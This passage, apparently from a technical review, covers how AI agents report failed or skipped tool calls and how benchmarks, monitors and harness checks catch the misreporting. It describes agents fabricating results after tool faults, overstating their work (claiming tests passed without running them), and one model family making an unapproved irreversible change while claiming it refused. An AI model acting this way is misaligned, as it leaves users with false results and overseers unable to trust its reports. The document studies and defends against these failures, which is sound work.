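| The customer is not entitled to a refund, and the agent does nothing and sends no reply | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |

An agent's final answer is the weakest evidence that it performed an action, because the agent can only report what it believes happened, and sometimes reports something else. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) describes the reverse of a false refund claim, in which the agent acted and then denied it. In a simulated IT department, the agent needed a board's approval before making an irreversible change. One family of models made the change without approval and said it had refused. Graders that relied on the transcript scored these runs as safe refusals, and only comparing the database before and after revealed the change.

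A trace is the best evidence of what the model asked for, but not of what the executor did. MANTRA's checks use only the names and arguments of the calls, so a call that the executor skipped would pass, as would every referral in MedAgentBench. The trace can reveal these omissions only if it includes a trustworthy record of which calls ran, such as the receipts that mark a rejected call as not executed.

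Final-state grading is the best way to detect a missing payment, provided that the grader reads the data directly rather than through the executor. It can't detect a missing read, because reads don't change the data. It also depends on the tools being correct. In τ²-bench's airline tasks, the grader gets the expected database by running a reference solution with the same tools as the agent. The cancellation tool never releases the seats, so they stay unavailable in both databases, and the databases match despite the error.

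A faulty tool can make the grader reward the wrong outcome. τ²-bench has a tool that adds data to a customer's phone plan. According to its description, it works only on active lines, but the code that should enforce this is disabled. In their audit, Bellibatlu and colleagues isolated this defect by constructing 1,120 runs in which the agent suspends a line, adds data to it and then reactivates it. The grader gave all of them full marks, but they all failed once the team repaired the tool so that it no longer added data to suspended lines. None of the reference solutions the team replayed triggered the defect, so real agents may rarely be affected.

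For the refund agent, a developer would need to combine the methods, using the payment service's records to check the refund, the trace to check that the agent did the policy check, and the final message to check what the agent told the customer. That takes more work than comparing one answer. It also requires services that the developer can reset between tests, which MedAgentBench's maintainers were trying to avoid.

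Before using any benchmark to evaluate a gate, a developer can run it with an executor that skips every call and returns a plausible success message. If the score barely drops, the benchmark can't measure the harm from skipping. On MedAgentBench, a gate that skipped every write and reported success would lose no points, because the benchmark's own harness already does the same. *MultiVerse*'s idle agent would not work for this test, because it writes no calls for the executor to skip.

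## Whether users learn that an action is missing

A benchmark's grader can compare an agent's report with the database, but a user usually has only the report. The user learns of a skipped call from the agent only if the executor reports the skip to the model and the model includes it in its report to the user. Most experiments on these two steps use tools that fail or return bad data, not calls that an executor skipped. They are still informative because in both cases the model must write its report without the result it requested.

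### Four agents and nine kinds of fault

Two experiments from November 2026 tested what agents do when a tool call goes wrong. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and web requests. Each task has a known answer and a second way to reach it. In each run, the test software disrupted one chosen call with one of nine faults, such as a timeout, a denied permission or a result with some data missing.

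The team sorted the outcomes of 2,100 runs into correct answers, fabricated answers and honest failures. "Fabricated" is a strong word here, because it covers any wrong or unsupported answer that the agent stated as fact.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
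| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

How often the agents fabricated an answer depended heavily on the kind of fault. When a tool refused permission, they fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs. In one such case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported $32,000 as the total revenue "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750.

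The 38.3% is probably an underestimate for partial data. The fault never took effect in 101 of its 324 runs, for example because the query returned a single row, which the software could not shorten.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested interfering with the same call each time and changing only what it returned. The agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a refusal. The last two differ by only about 12 runs out of 324, which could be chance. For a skipped read, an empty result may therefore be only a little worse than a refusal, but a plausible, incomplete result is much worse than either.

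### A second model as monitor

The team then added a monitor, a second, stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that follows the agent's trace. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether its figures appear in any tool result and recalculates simple totals.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor averaged 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took about 11 steps. Since the monitor is a stronger model than any of the agents, some of the gain may come from its advice on how to do the task.

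The monitor helped least when agents received partial data, which is also when they fabricated most. Fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor responds to errors, and a partial result doesn't contain one, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs. The code that checks figures can't help much either, because a total computed from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. An executor's invented "ok" would probably get past this monitor in the same way.

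Telling the agents never to make up a value had the same weakness. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when permission was refused, but rose from 38% to 40% when the data was partial.

### Failures marked "error" and failures marked "ok"

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied how much depends on the status in a tool's reply. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, for 688 values, such as account balances, that it could get only from a tool. The tool never returned a usable value. Its replies carried `status: error` in a quarter of cases and `status: ok` in the rest.

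The team counted an answer as dishonest if the model presented a value it did not have or gave a false reason for withholding one. None of the 172 answers was dishonest when the tool result had `status: error`. With `status: ok`, 45.3% of answers were dishonest when the tool had blacked out the value, 23.3% when the value was garbled, and 8.1% when the result was empty.

Tool results that were cut off before the value led to dishonest answers only 3.5% of the time. The apparent conflict with Kaynar and colleagues probably arises because a model can still get a plausible total from half a sales table, but has nothing to report when a reply stops before the balance.

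An executor can always detect that it skipped a call, so it can easily mark its reply as an error. The developer may also have to tell the model how to respond to that error. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts supplied by nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for handling a failed tool.

The team's fix was an instruction to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before every answer, which cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. A program can also search for the line and show the user a warning, whatever the rest of the answer contains. However, every tool call in this benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would score perfectly. Before relying on the line, a developer would have to check how often the instruction makes the model reject good results.

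A notice can also get lost between the executor and the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a harness that truncated tool results at 6,000 characters, which affected 3,827 of 11,189 results. Among the truncated results, one field reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls, while another reached it in 99.3%. A skip message at the end of a long result could disappear in the same way, so putting the message first is safer.

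### A count that cannot be right

The other November experiment gave agents an explicit warning. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) built a catalogue of 400 records and asked agents to count those that met two or three conditions. The catalogue's server had faults, such as not applying one of the conditions, but it always returned a success code and a believable number.

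A program can detect many of these faults without having the right answer. For any conditions A and B,

count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A).

Suppose a catalogue has 120 liver samples, 70 of them frozen. An agent asks for the number of frozen liver samples, and the harness sends two further queries, one for liver samples that are not frozen and one for all liver samples. A working server returns 70, 50 and 120, so the first two counts add up to the third. A server that ignores the condition about freezing returns 120 all three times, so the first two counts add up to 240 instead of 120.

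A failed check proves that at least one of the three counts is wrong, but not which one. A server that handles "frozen" correctly and mishandles "not frozen" would fail the check even though the agent's own count was right. The check also misses faults that keep the sum correct.

### Why a warning was not enough

Dip and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with different responses to a failed check:

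| When a count fails the check | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers with no fault |
|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| The harness adds a warning | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| The harness adds a warning, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| The harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A warning alone had almost no effect. In a related test, a separate model reviewed each result and the outcome of the check, and told the agent if a count looked suspect. The agents still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of those runs.

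The agents evidently registered the warnings, since their stated confidence fell to 0.43 in runs with a warning from an earlier version of the check, compared with 1.00 when nothing was wrong. But only 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so in most cases the user got a wrong number and no sign that the harness had flagged it.

The agents seem to have treated a number as the only acceptable answer, which would explain why a short sentence allowing them to abstain helped so much. It didn't help every model, though. Even with that sentence, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across models.

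With withholding, by contrast, the harness removes the failed count, reports to the agent that the count could not be verified, and accepts only a count that has passed the check. If the agent submits an unverified count, the harness rejects it twice and then itself answers that the count cannot be determined. The user therefore learns of the problem even if the model would not have reported it. In a version that left the failed count visible, up to 24.8% of answers were wrong for some models, partly because agents kept trying other queries until one passed.

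The warning's effect varied across three OpenAI models. With the warning, wrong answers from GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 89.4% to 11.3%, while those from GPT-5.6 Luna went from 59.0% to 63.2%. When the count was withheld, all three models were wrong at most 1.4% of the time. These runs took place on the internal platform of Genentech, a biotechnology company. Genentech doesn't allow the team to release the logs, so outsiders cannot check what the models told the user.

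### What withholding costs

The harness prevents wrong answers mostly by responding "cannot be determined". When the server had a fault, 95.8% of answers were of this kind, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often faults occur. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of requests meet a fault, an agent without the check answers 90% of questions and gets 24.6% of those answers wrong. With withholding, it answers 67% and gets 3.3% of them wrong. Out of 100 questions, the user loses about three correct answers and avoids about 20 wrong ones. That is worthwhile for most purposes, but the estimate is for faults that the check can detect. On six new kinds of fault, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

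The team also had the harness try to repair the count by computing it another way. On the new faults, 49 of its repairs were wrong but were labeled as verified by the harness. This is worse for a user than no check, because the wrong number comes with an assurance that it is right.

### The nearest tests of a skip message

None of these experiments tests a gate that skips a call because it predicts the result will be useless. Liu and colleagues do not report trying other wordings of ToolGate's skip message.

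The closest test comes from October 2026. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, took 557 questions and removed the relevant articles from a searchable copy of Wikipedia, so that no search could find the answer. An ordinary search tool returns the best matches it has, however irrelevant. The team replaced these with five different notices and measured how often the model admitted that it did not know. The figures below are averages for Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5:

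| What the search tool returns | Model says it does not know |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 21% |
| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 24% |
| An empty list | 70% |
| The code `NULL_RESULT` | 70% |
| The code and an explanation that the search found nothing reliable | 76% |
| The same, with advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 89% |

As with the suspect counts, a warning did little while the bad passages were still visible. Removing them had by far the largest effect, and clear wording added to it. An empty list worked as well as the bare code, which is consistent with the small difference Kaynar and colleagues found between an empty result and a refusal.

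The notice had little effect on stronger models. With the explanation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered that they did not know in only 3.2% of cases, compared with 1.4% for ordinary search. They answered from memory instead, and were right 39% of the time. Adding an instruction to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, raised the rate of "don't know" answers to 17.3%. Search-R1, a model trained to search, almost never gave such an answer. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning mentioned a finding that no search had returned.

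These notices report a failed search, whereas a skip message reports that no search happened. The questions also had no findable answer, so giving up was the right response. After a false skip, an answer does exist, and a model that obeys a clear skip message still won't give it to the user, although the message makes the mistake visible.

Two other studies involve calls that actually did not run. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine public research services with one search filter misnamed. Without any check on their requests, the agents answered 3.5% of questions correctly, because the services often ignored the unknown filter and returned counts that were too high. When the harness rejected such requests before sending them, the agents answered 70.8% correctly. This is the best result for refusing a call in any of these experiments, probably because the agent could correct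 the filter and call again. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), adding a reason to a bare denial cut blocked calls from 983 to 719, but task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance.

Advice on what to do next also seems to help when results are shortened. *TurnCost* (2026) examined programming agents whose harness had cut off a long output. The agents narrowed their next query in 76.9% of cases when the truncation notice suggested how, and in 44.0% when it only marked the cut. The comparison is rough because only 50 notices lacked a suggestion and the two kinds were not randomly assigned.

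The position of a notice can matter as much as its wording. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested errors that no retry could fix. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped calling the tool 95% of the time when the error came back in the ordinary way. Deleting the failed call from the conversation and adding a note about it to the user's earlier message reduced this to 2%. Keeping the failed call and putting the same note in a new message after it raised it to 100%. Llama-3.1-8B also had trouble stopping when the call was deleted, but most of the other models showed little difference. These results are still a good reason for an executor to leave a skipped call in the conversation and put the skip message after it.

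### From the model to the user

Woo and colleagues also tested whether the model tells the user about a refusal. They ran Qwen Code with two models on six programming tasks that each required data from a service that refused access. The agent told the user about the refusal in 7 of the 12 runs, and in the other 5 it wrote a result file with data it had never received.

The team then had the harness add a note after the refusal, saying that retrying would not help and ending with "Tell the user what happened." The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a result file. Twelve runs are few, and the models were small, but a developer could easily add this one-sentence instruction to a skip message.

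An agent may also leave something out when no tool has failed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security review in which GPT-5.6 Terra never opened 25 of the 100 files. Its report listed the areas it had covered and did not mention the unopened files. The list may have been accurate, but a client would reasonably assume that the agent had read all the files.

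*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports left out about 91% of the actions in their logs. Leaving actions out isn't a fault in itself, since users don't need to hear about every file the agent opened, but it means they can't conclude anything from an action's absence from the report. Agents also report actions they never took. One reported "All tests pass" after it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them.

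When agents misreport their work, they tend to overstate it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested 100 at a time. A user who got no error message would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

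### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

Experiments end after a few minutes, so they can't show how long a missing action goes unnoticed in ordinary use. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents failures in one personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner's messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 failures during which every automatic indicator stayed green. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of them.

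In one incident, a new daily analysis never ran. The job had passed its tests and was on the system's list of jobs, but nobody had added it to the operating system's schedule. Three small bugs hid the omission. In one of them, the program that installs the schedule didn't check whether the installation had worked, so it printed a green tick even when the system had rejected the schedule. The logs showed no error because the job had never started.

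In another incident, 67 of the system's 827 automatic checks did not run but were recorded as passes for months. The program that runs the checks reads the code for each one from a named field in a file, and the code for these 67 was in a field with a different name. The program found nothing there, so it ran an empty piece of code and recorded a pass. The problem was discovered when Wu introduced a deliberate fault to test a new check, and the check still passed.

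In the 13-hour failure, the messaging software silently dropped the model's replies before they reached the owner. The assistant had accidentally saved some notes under a file name that the system reserved, `HEARTBEAT.md`. Text in this file makes the model reply with a short code when nothing needs attention, and the messaging software deletes the code before delivery. The owner therefore kept sending messages and received nothing, although each component was working as designed.

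The 60-day failure was a backup that the operating system had been blocking. It took so long to diagnose partly because the operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the system recorded as "normal". A model can misinterpret an empty result in the same way.

Wu also found that the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could not have caught it. The checks added afterwards would have blocked a repeat of 13 of them. Such checks are useful against known failures, but someone has to notice a new failure first. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the assistant's output as a user would, and has a program compare the list of jobs with the actual schedule. That comparison would have found the missing analysis on the first day.

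All of this evidence comes from one system, whose two operators, Wu and Anthropic's model Claude, classified the incidents themselves without independent review. Claude also drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The figure of roughly 70% covers only failures that tests had already missed, so it does not show that people are generally better than tests at finding faults. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are missing from the record, so the true range may extend beyond 60 days.

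### Claude Code and the deleted reasoning

In the spring of 2026, a much larger group of users had a similar experience when software deleted part of a model's context, rather than a tool call, to save time. People noticed the effects before the company found the cause.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit and tool call. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change the company released on 26 March. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would delete the older reasoning once, when the user came back. By then the session's text would have dropped out of the cache, so shortening the conversation would make it quicker and cheaper to resume.

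A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so each request kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

The change probably also undid some of the savings it was meant to produce. Because it deleted text on every turn, requests no longer matched the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some people used up their allowances faster than expected.

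The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It was hard to reproduce because it affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments helped to hide it. Such sessions seemed rare to the testers but were ordinary for some users. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on one computer, and estimated spending more time in old sessions than in new ones.

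Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after releasing it, and published its explanation later that month. Two other changes had also lowered the quality of Claude Code's work that spring, so the complaints can't all be due to the deleted reasoning. The overlap made the cause harder to find, because different users had different problems at different times. According to Fortune (2026), some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce.
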